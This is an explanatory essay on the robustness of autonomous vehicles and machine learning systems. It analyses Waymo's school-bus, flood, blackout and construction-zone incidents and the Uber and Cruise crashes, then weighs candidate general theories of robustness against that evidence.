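On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's stated reason, that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA is asking whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and opening a query does not mean it has found that the fix failed.

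The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the period from the fix to the query contains roughly 35 school weeks. If the later incidents were spread over all 35 weeks, the weekly number could have fallen by almost three quarters and most incidents would still have come after the fix. But if they ended in March, as Waymo's reply suggests, they happened within about 15 school weeks, and the weekly number fell by at most about 40%. The fleet was also growing, so the rate per mile may have fallen further.

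Waymo and the school district also apply different standards. The law requires a driver to stop for every bus, whereas Waymo compares its cars with human drivers. Its safety board looked at how often people pass school buses before it decided on the recall. The cars could be better than human drivers on average and still have broken the law 24 times in one city.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

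The car's perception had worked, but the property was too weak because it let the software slow the car for floodwater on faster roads without stopping it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It had no permanent fix when it filed the report on 6 May, but it had narrowed the operational design domain on the day of the incident. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

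A month later, another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo monitors flood alerts from the National Weather Service, but the car reached the water before the agency had issued any, according to Claims Journal (2026). The next day Waymo said it had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio was already suspended. Excluding floods from the disturbance set had protected the cars only when Waymo knew early enough that a flood was coming. The trip that began on a wet road and reached a frozen bridge had the same problem.

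SFist, a San Francisco news site, suggested that Waymo had probably over-corrected after earlier cars stopped in traffic for small puddles. This explanation is a conjecture based on a Reddit video. The recall filing does not include any such correction, and it covers software going back to March 2022, so any over-correction would probably be more than four years old.

A trade-off between the two errors exists in any case. Let $p$ be the probability that the water is impassable, $C_s$ the cost of stopping needlessly and $C_f$ the cost of driving into a flood. Stopping is the better choice when

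$$p > \frac{C_s}{C_s + C_f}.$$

If driving into a flood is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the probability $p$ of a flood is above about 0.1%. Unless it can judge the depth of water very well, it will stop for many harmless puddles. On a 40 mph road, those stops are also risky because the driver behind may not brake in time. Raising the threshold would reduce needless stops but make the car more likely to drive into a flood, whereas measuring depth more accurately can reduce both errors.

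### The San Francisco blackout

A power failure on 20 December 2025 cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the reply.

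In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The first few hours passed without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, replies took longer, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. In total, it recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark signals. In more than 96% of all these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

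An example with invented numbers shows how such a queue forms. Suppose 800 cars each need a confirmation after 80 minutes of driving on average, and the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Only 10 a minute arrive, so replies are prompt. In a blackout, each car needs a confirmation after 30 minutes. With all the cars moving, that would be 27 requests a minute, more than the staff can handle. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the others generate only 20 requests a minute. If $W$ is the number of waiting cars, then

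$$\frac{800 - W}{30} = 20, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W = 200.$$

A quarter of the fleet is now stopped in the street, and each car waits 10 minutes for an answer, although no car has become worse at crossing an intersection.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's account, identified 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, most of it on hold. The city acknowledges that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the outage.

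Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, noticed that some of Waymo's robotaxis were blocking each other. He writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

The claim held for one car with a remote worker free to help at a dark signal, but the city needed hundreds of cars and their shared staff to handle hundreds of dark signals at once. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so cars there request fewer confirmations.

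### The same mistake in many cars

Cars with the same software can also fail together even when they aren't waiting for the same staff. On 19 April 2026, five Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

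If such errors were independent and happened once a week on average, the chance of seven or more on a given day would be about one in five billion. More likely, cars with the same software encountered similar arrangements of cones. Human drivers differ, so a confusing row of cones usually misleads only some of them.

The statistics are weaker for rare events that affect a whole city, because the rule of three assumes independent failures and a fleet's cars succeed or fail largely together in a blackout. The number of independent trials is therefore closer to the number of blackouts than to the number of miles driven. If a fleet of 800 or 8,000 cars got through ten large blackouts without a serious jam, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing in the next one would still be 26%.

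### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and an operator sat in the driver's seat, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

Smart Cities Dive reports that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 40 mph, a car travels 100 metres in that time, and hard braking at 7 m/s² would stop it in about 23 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and each change reset the tracking, according to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the events. Without earlier positions to compare, the software could not determine that she was moving into the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to swerve around her as if she were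 standing still.

The car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking hard then would have reduced the speed at impact to about 10 mph, but Uber's developers had disabled the automatic emergency braking because it behaved erratically, and the car began to slow only gradually. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device and did not see Herzberg in time. Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one less than five months earlier.

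The disturbance set was too small because the software was not designed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The human backup also failed. The tracking fault also shows that bounding the error in a person's position is not enough. Such a bound could have held throughout, because the software located Herzberg well enough to plan a path around her. A safety proof would also have needed a bound on the error in her velocity, which the software estimated badly after each reset.

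Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That would have left about 70 metres, ample room to stop. But Uber had already studied this crash, so its claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). In its recall report to NHTSA the following month, Cruise said the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and so moved the car out of traffic. The company changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after a similar crash.

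The other driver caused the first collision, and the Cruise car may have been unable to avoid the second. The Cruise car then caused further harm by dragging the person during a manoeuvre that is useful after a minor bump but dangerous when someone is under the car. The safe-distance proofs would not have covered this harm, because they establish that no collision occurs. Crash counts don't reveal it either, because the dragging was not counted as another crash.

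The Cruise car and the Waymos at the school buses should have stayed still. But during the blackout, cars that stayed still blocked traffic and an ambulance, so "when in doubt, stop" is not always a safe rule. Smith has pushed for years for the engineering standard on driving automation to set a minimum for what counts as a safe fallback. He argues that pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not should fall short of that minimum.

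### From cases to rates

A single well-documented case can refute a claim about every disturbance in a set. For example, one case of a car passing a stopped school bus disproves the claim that the car always stops for school buses. But published cases, however many there are, cannot show whether driverless cars pass school buses more often than human drivers do, because the cases are not a random sample.

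NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation because of a media report, when it had only one incident on file. It judged that more incidents were likely, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. A district without them would presumably have recorded fewer violations. Six vehicles passed that bus, but the NTSB investigated only the driverless one, so a count of federal investigations would omit the human drivers' violations.

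Besides publicity, incomplete reporting and disclosure bias the record. SFMTA says that its blackout figures greatly understate the disruption to public transport because its staff were too busy keeping the service running to file reports. Waymo voluntarily disclosed its total number of stops but keeps detailed data on their locations and durations confidential.

Early descriptions of an incident can also be wrong. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA wrote that she had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later studied video and found that she had got out of the last of five cars queuing at an intersection and crossed in front of that car, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph before it braked. With a half-second delay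 and braking at 8 m/s², it would have needed about 7.4 metres to stop, compared with 3.5 metres from 10 mph. Whether 17 mph was too fast depends on whether the software should have allowed for a child stepping out of that queue.

To calculate a failure rate from case reports, an analyst also needs to know how often the cars were in the same situation without failing. The 24 violations in Austin would be a rate of 2.4% if Waymo's cars had encountered 1,000 stopped school buses there, and 0.24% if they had encountered 10,000. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). NHTSA kept even the total number of incidents confidential in its November 2026 filing, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

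## Proposed general principles, tested against the evidence

A general theory of robustness would have to account for at least five findings from the experiments and from the road.

- Training for average accuracy does little for the worst case. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies about 95% of photographs correctly, but none of them under attack. Even with training aimed at the worst case, the record is about 74%.
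- Varied training data helps more against natural shifts than against deliberate attacks. Seeing drawings taught CLIP to recognise drawings, while millions of games left KataGo with a weakness that an attacker could find.
- Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where they drive, though no theorem predicted it.
- Some fixes do not hold. New attackers beat every defended Go program, and Waymos went on passing school buses after a software update.
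- People cope with new situations after little practice. A beginner at Go can learn to avoid KataGo's mistake from one explanation. A learner driver needs tens of hours at the wheel, though after a childhood of watching traffic, while Waymo's scaling experiment used 500,000 hours of driving.

### Is robustness conserved?

Bode's integral implies that a linear feedback loop can suppress disturbances at some frequencies only by amplifying them at others. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle proposed a similar tradeoff for any system that design or evolution has tuned to perform well in an uncertain environment. They argued that such a system withstands the disturbances it was tuned for but becomes extremely sensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances.

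Their example is a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each either empty or occupied by a tree. A spark lands on one square, and if there is a tree there, it burns along with every tree connected to it. The yield is the share of the grid still covered by trees afterwards. If a forester plants at random, the yield peaks when trees cover about 59% of the squares, because above that density most trees belong to one connected cluster. If the forester instead adds each tree where it most increases the expected yield, the yield can exceed 90%. This produces dense patches of trees separated by firebreaks, with small patches where sparks are common and large ones where they are rare.

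Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out the best patch sizes for a continuous version of the forest. In a patch of area $s$, where sparks land with density $p$, the expected fire damage per unit of land is $ps$. The firebreak's length grows with $\sqrt{s}$, so firebreaks take up a share $k/\sqrt{s}$ of the land, where $k$ depends on their width. The sum of the two losses is smallest when

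$$s = \left(\frac{k}{2p}\right)^{2/3}.$$

Suppose the western half of a forest gets 1,000 sparks for every one in the eastern half. The best eastern patches are then $1{,}000^{2/3} = 100$ times as large as the western ones. With a suitable $k$, the forester makes 400 small patches in the west and 4 large ones in the east. The table compares this design with two others.

| Design | Land used for firebreaks | Average burnt, sparks as expected | Average burnt, sparks equally likely everywhere | Largest possible fire |
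|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 patches west, 4 east | 0.27% | 0.14% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 242 equal patches | 0.27% | 0.41% | 0.41% | 0.41% |
| 400 patches west, 16 east | 0.30% | 0.13% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

With the same amount of firebreak, the tailored forest loses a third as much as the uniform forest when sparks fall as expected, but 15 times as much when they fall evenly. A single tree growing in a firebreak between two eastern patches would let a fire burn a quarter of the forest.

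The last row is evidence against strict conservation. Twelve more patches in the east reduce the largest fire to a quarter of its size, while the expected harvest falls by only 0.016% of the forest. Newman and his colleagues found the same effect on a grid of 128 by 128 squares when they made the forester averse to large losses. The yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 or 0.888, depending on the strength of the aversion, while very large fires became much rarer. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that such forests would be more robust to flawed firebreaks and changed sparks. In other models, caution could reduce performance more.

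The forest is a deliberately unrealistic model of a pattern that Carlson and Doyle also saw in power grids, computer networks and living cells. Water can flow without turbulence in a straight, smooth pipe under conditions that would make it turbulent in a rough, twisting one, but slight roughness or vibration can make the smooth flow turbulent too. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a more formal version for networks with linear dynamics, where general measures of performance and robustness trade off against each other and no design can optimise both. *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008) looked for the pattern in three models of cell division and linked the fragile mechanisms to the targets of cancer drugs in clinical trials.

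The idea explains how a system can perform excellently on average and still have a serious weakness. KataGo trained mostly on positions that strong players produce, just as the forester put most of the firebreaks in the west. The idea also fits the school-bus failures, because features that Waymo had added for one purpose caused harm after an update elsewhere in the software.

A system that improved against one disturbance without getting worse against any other would count against conservation. The CIFAR-10 records come close to showing this. Between 2017 and 2024, the record-holding networks became more accurate both under attack and on unaltered photographs. A defender of the principle could reply that the newer networks must be fragile to something nobody has tested, but the same reply could be made to any evidence, so a fair test needs a list of disturbances fixed in advance. The records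 are still consistent with a weaker claim, that designers face a trade-off when their resources are fixed, because the newer networks had more parameters, data and computing power.

### Scale and coverage

Robustness may depend mostly on resources. Under Bubeck and Sellke's law, a model needs many parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly, and Waymo's larger networks drove better than its smaller ones. The range of situations in the training data seems to matter at least as much as model size, since the variety of CLIP's training images accounted for nearly all of its extra robustness.

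Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, calls progress in driving a "march of nines". In an October 2025 interview, which *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem* quotes at length, he estimated that each further nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, as alyssavance had also estimated. Going from 90% to 99% is then as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Karpathy loosely recalled that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. At that pace, it would take 8 to 12 years to close the gap of five nines that Vance estimated between a good text generator and a human driver.

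The idea that each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of rare events. If situation $k$ has a frequency proportional to $1/k^2$, reducing the chance of meeting a new situation tenfold takes a hundred times the mileage. The work per nine can stay constant only if each mile takes much less effort. So far this has been happening. Waymo's driverless total rose from about 50 million miles at the end of 2024 to 271 million in June 2026, and at that rate it would grow a hundredfold in about four years. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said in early 2025 that the fleet encounters situations about every week or month that a driver might encounter once in a lifetime. If a lifetime's driving is 800,000 miles, the fleet now covers that distance in a day and a half.

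The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, argued in 2023 that more data will not be enough, because nobody can list all the odd things that happen on a street, and a system that depends on similarity to its training data has no other way to handle them. A person who has rarely seen a parade can still work out that they should stop and wait. Marcus had made the same argument in 2016, and he thought that rain and snow had become less of a problem since then but unusual situations had not. His newest example was a driverless car stuck in wet concrete.

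Self-driving cars will almost certainly always encounter something new, and no crash record could refute that. Evidence can test the stronger claim that cars without human-like reasoning cannot be safer than human drivers. Waymo's injury record counts against this claim within the areas Waymo has chosen. But Marcus and Karpathy both point out that people in remote centres still help driverless cars, and these people may supply some of the missing common sense. Karpathy added that he had no inside knowledge of Waymo. If a fleet's requests for help per mile fell almost to zero in varied conditions and its crash rate stayed low, little of Marcus's objection would remain.

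Scale is hard to rely on against deliberate attacks, since reaching even 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be impractically expensive with the 2024 method. Scale also doesn't explain how people manage with so little practice. The strongest evidence against this view would be performance that stopped improving as data was added. For example, if a company added millions of snowy miles to its training data and its cars kept crashing in snow at the same rate, something other than coverage would be missing.

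### Does robustness need a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain assumptions, every sufficiently robust agent must have learned a causal model. Such a model specifies which variables influence which others and how strongly, so it predicts what happens when one of them changes. For example, a driver who has never crossed a frozen bridge may still slow down before one because she knows that cold air reaches a bridge from below as well as from above.

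In their setting, an agent observes some variables of its environment, makes one decision and receives a utility, which is a score for the outcome. A directed graph connects each variable to its direct causes, and the variables have the joint distribution

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{direct causes of } v_i).$$

A local intervention replaces a variable's value $v$ with $f(v)$, where $f$ does not depend on the other variables. It can set the value to a constant or shift it by a fixed amount, for example. A mixture picks one of several interventions at random with known probabilities. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls below the best possible.

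Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all tasks of this kind, the best decisions under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and all its probabilities for the variables that affect the utility. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under each mixture, its decisions determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. Some weak causal links may then be impossible to detect. They also proved the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find good decisions after any such intervention.

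The proof recovers the model by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Take a system that must decide whether to show an ice warning, and gets 1 point for being right and 0 for being wrong. Suppose that forcing the air below freezing produces ice on the road with probability 0.8. An experimenter tells the system that this intervention happens with probability $1-\lambda$, and that with probability $\lambda$ someone instead heats the road, so that there is certainly no ice. The expected advantage of showing the warning is

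$$(1-\lambda)(0.8 - 0.2) - \lambda = 0.6 - 1.6\lambda.$$

The best decision therefore changes at $\lambda = 0.375$. An experimenter who doesn't know the probability of ice can raise $\lambda$ until the warning disappears and calculate that probability, 0.8, from the switching point. If cold air had no effect on ice, forcing the air temperature below freezing would not move the switching point. Similar experiments on the other variables recover the rest of the model. A system with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between 0.34 and 0.41, which still places the probability of ice between 0.76 and 0.84.

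These assumptions are strong, because the agent must do well under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it cannot observe. A self-driving car, for example, would have to drive well on a street where someone had swapped the meanings of red and green, provided the car knew about the swap. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes needs only part of the causal model, but they did not prove this. Their definition of an intervention also does not naturally cover a change that introduces a new kind of variable, as the arrival of the first electric scooters did.

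The theorem also excludes tasks in which the decision affects the utility by changing the environment. It covers classifying a picture but not steering a car, because steering affects what the car meets next. Richens and Everitt used this restriction mainly to simplify the proof. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up paper that, according to its title, has the same result "even under mediation", meaning when the agent's actions do change its environment.

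Here, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as the model, so an observer could extract the model from them. A giant table listing the right decision for every intervention would also qualify. The theorem applies however the agent came by its decisions, so it gives no reason to prefer building causal structure into a system over training a large network. Surprisingly, one decision is enough to recover causal relations between hidden variables.

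The theorem also implies that the company with the Phoenix detector cannot adapt to every change in the images or the labels without knowing whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. Data from one place usually fit both possibilities. This agrees with the older impossibility results for domain adaptation.

A causal model would explain how people handle new situations and why a detector that relies on bright pavement fails in snow. Nobody claims that Waymo's cars are robust to all interventions, so their record neither conflicts with the theorem nor shows that the cars have a causal model. Observations cannot refute the theorem if its proof is valid, but they could refute the idea that robustness in practice depends on causal knowledge. Researchers would need to find a system that copes with many interventions absent from its training, even though its decisions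 imply a badly wrong causal model of the same variables.

### Layers and backups

A car can also be robust because of how its parts fit together, even if no single part is very reliable. Doyle and other control theorists develop this idea in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (Nakahira and colleagues, 2019) and *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024), which proposes a quantitative framework for layers that run at different speeds. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) describes the principle in animals. Nerves trade speed against accuracy, but a fast, inaccurate layer and a slow, accurate one can together produce behaviour that is both fast and accurate.

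Suppose a gust pushes a car sideways at 50 cm per second. An accurate planner that needs a full second to react lets the car drift 50 cm. A fast reflex reacts after a tenth of a second but cancels only 90% of the push, so the car drifts 5 cm at first and then another 5 cm every second, or 3 metres a minute. If the reflex acts first and the planner corrects the remainder after a second, the car drifts less than 10 cm. The two layers have to be different, because a second reflex with the same 10% error would leave the car drifting as before.

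Redundancy, having a second component that can do the first one's job, also depends on differences between the components. Suppose two channels for detecting obstacles each fail once in 10,000 attempts. If their failures are independent, both fail together with probability

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}.$$

If a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, the probability is about

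$$0.1 \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-5},$$

a thousand times higher. A third channel with the same shared weakness would hardly help. To get close to $10^{-8}$, the company would have to make sure that no more than about one failure in 10,000 has a shared cause.

Independent development does not guarantee independent failures. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran them on a million test inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are harder, and different programmers make similar mistakes on them. Learned systems probably share this problem, because networks with different designs often misclassify the same altered image.

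Of all the proposals, architecture most naturally explains how a fleet can be safer than human drivers even though its neural networks are fragile. The company restricts where the cars go, several kinds of sensor observe the same street, and a car can slow down or ask for help. The incidents often involve a missing layer, as in the Uber crash, or a shared one, as in the San Francisco blackout. Layers can also interfere with each other, as Waymo's bus features and its new prediction software did.

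Architecture does not explain why varied data helps a single image classifier, so it cannot fully explain robustness. Comparing fleets could show how much architecture contributes to safety. Karpathy considers Tesla's approach more scalable than Waymo's, which he associates with many sensors. If cars with one kind of sensor, one network and no remote staff matched Waymo's crash rate on the same streets, the case for layered architecture would be much weaker. The comparison would require reliable mileage and crash data from both companies.

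### Robustness as geometry

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, describes every loss of robustness as an escape across a boundary. A score $f$ is positive while the system keeps a given property, such as detecting a pedestrian, and zero at the boundary. Realistic inputs form an $m$-dimensional surface $M$ inside the much larger space of all inputs, and a probability distribution $\mu$ specifies how common each region of the surface is. A "gauge" measures the size of a change, and a mechanism determines which paths an attacker or a natural process can take.

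The escape energy $\phi(x)$ is the smallest change, as measured by the gauge, with which an allowed path from $x$ can reach the boundary. For a budget $\delta$, the vulnerable mass is

$$\mu\{x \in M : \phi(x) \le \delta\}.$$

If the gauge is the largest change to any pixel value and all changes are allowed, $\phi$ is the usual margin of an image. The vulnerable mass is then the share of correctly classified images that an attacker with budget $\delta$ can push to the boundary.

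Huang's first main result concerns how many more inputs become vulnerable when the budget rises by a small amount $t$. Within a region where the geometry is uniform, the additional mass grows in proportion to

$$t^{(m-d)/\beta}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of directions along the surface in which the escape energy stays level, and $\beta$ describes how it rises in the others, with 1 for a straight slope and 2 for a parabola. At an ordinary boundary, the energy changes steadily in only one direction, so $d = m-1$ and $\beta = 1$, and doubling $t$ doubles the additional mass. If the energy rises like a parabola from a level valley floor, the exponent is one half, so a budget increase of 0.01 adds mass in proportion to $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$.

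Huang states the law for almost every budget, but exponents below 1 can occur only at exceptional budgets, such as the one at which a whole valley floor becomes vulnerable at once. This is because the vulnerable mass never falls as the budget grows, and by a theorem of Lebesgue, such a quantity has a finite slope at almost every point.

Another theorem describes the shape of the newly vulnerable region under magnification. If the region's width is a small fraction $h$ of the viewing window's, it fills a share of the window proportional to $h^{m-d}$. Ignoring constants, when $h = 0.1$, random samples from the window hit the region about one time in ten with one direction of change and about once in 100,000 with five. This would help explain why random tests miss weaknesses that a directed search finds.

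The last part of the theory is about attacks. An attacker usually has only local information, such as the slope of the loss at the current image, which may point away from the shortest path to a misclassified image. Huang groups starting images by the sequence of local directions the attack follows from them, and bounds how fast the largest group can break up as the attack proceeds. When that group breaks up, the budget needed for a successful attack can differ greatly between neighbouring images.

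Huang calls the scope structural rather than algorithmic. The theory describes attacks, certificates and data geometry in common terms, but it takes the surface, the gauge and the mechanism as given. The Phoenix company would still need a gauge under which snow is a small change and a missing pedestrian is a large one. The theory also doesn't predict how the vulnerable mass changes with more data or a larger network, so it can describe most of the five findings but not explain them.

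Measurements could still provide evidence that it does not describe real networks. Researchers could record the share of vulnerable images at many closely spaced budgets, estimate $m$, $d$ and $\beta$ separately, and compare the growth in that share with the predicted exponent. If the growth did not match the prediction in most trained networks, the theorems would remain valid, but their regularity assumptions would not hold for those networks.

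### The case against any general theory

Every proposal so far requires someone to decide which disturbances count. The forester must know the distribution of sparks, the causal theorem requires a list of variables, and Huang's proposal requires a gauge. Sceptics conclude that making this choice is most of the problem. No one can deduce from a theorem about networks or feedback loops whether a street will have snow, scooters or wet concrete.

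Wang and colleagues offer a single formal definition of robustness for statistics, optimisation and machine learning, but it takes the set of possible conditions as given. A sceptic can use this as an argument against a general theory, although Wang and colleagues do not. Majumdar goes further and argues that claims of general competence are undefined, rather than false, until someone specifies the tasks, their distribution and the available resources. He similarly objects to "human-level" as a standard, because people differ and are adapted to particular tasks. The crash statistics give him some support, since two reasonable benchmarks for human drivers in San Francisco differ by a factor of five.

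Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it has such a property. The argument follows the pattern of Rice's theorem, a classical result about what programs can determine about the behaviour of other programs. The argument does not rule out proofs about particular systems. Verifiers have proved thousands of claims about individual networks, and they may time out without an answer on the rest.

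The sceptical argument is right about pure mathematics, but a general theory could be partly empirical. The theory of bridges relies on measurements of steel's strength, and it still works in cities where nobody has built a bridge before. Real-world disturbances may also follow regular patterns, even though logic does not require them to. A network's accuracy before a natural shift often predicts its accuracy afterwards, although there are exceptions, so this is not a law. Waymo's injury rates differ by less than a factor of two across five areas, which also hints at regularity, but Waymo chose those areas.

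Successful predictions would refute the sceptics. Before entering Minneapolis, a company could publish the injury rate it expects there in January, with a margin of error and a method that uses only weather records and data from other places. One correct prediction might be luck, but if the same method kept working for cities chosen by someone outside the company, choosing the disturbance set would have become part of the theory.
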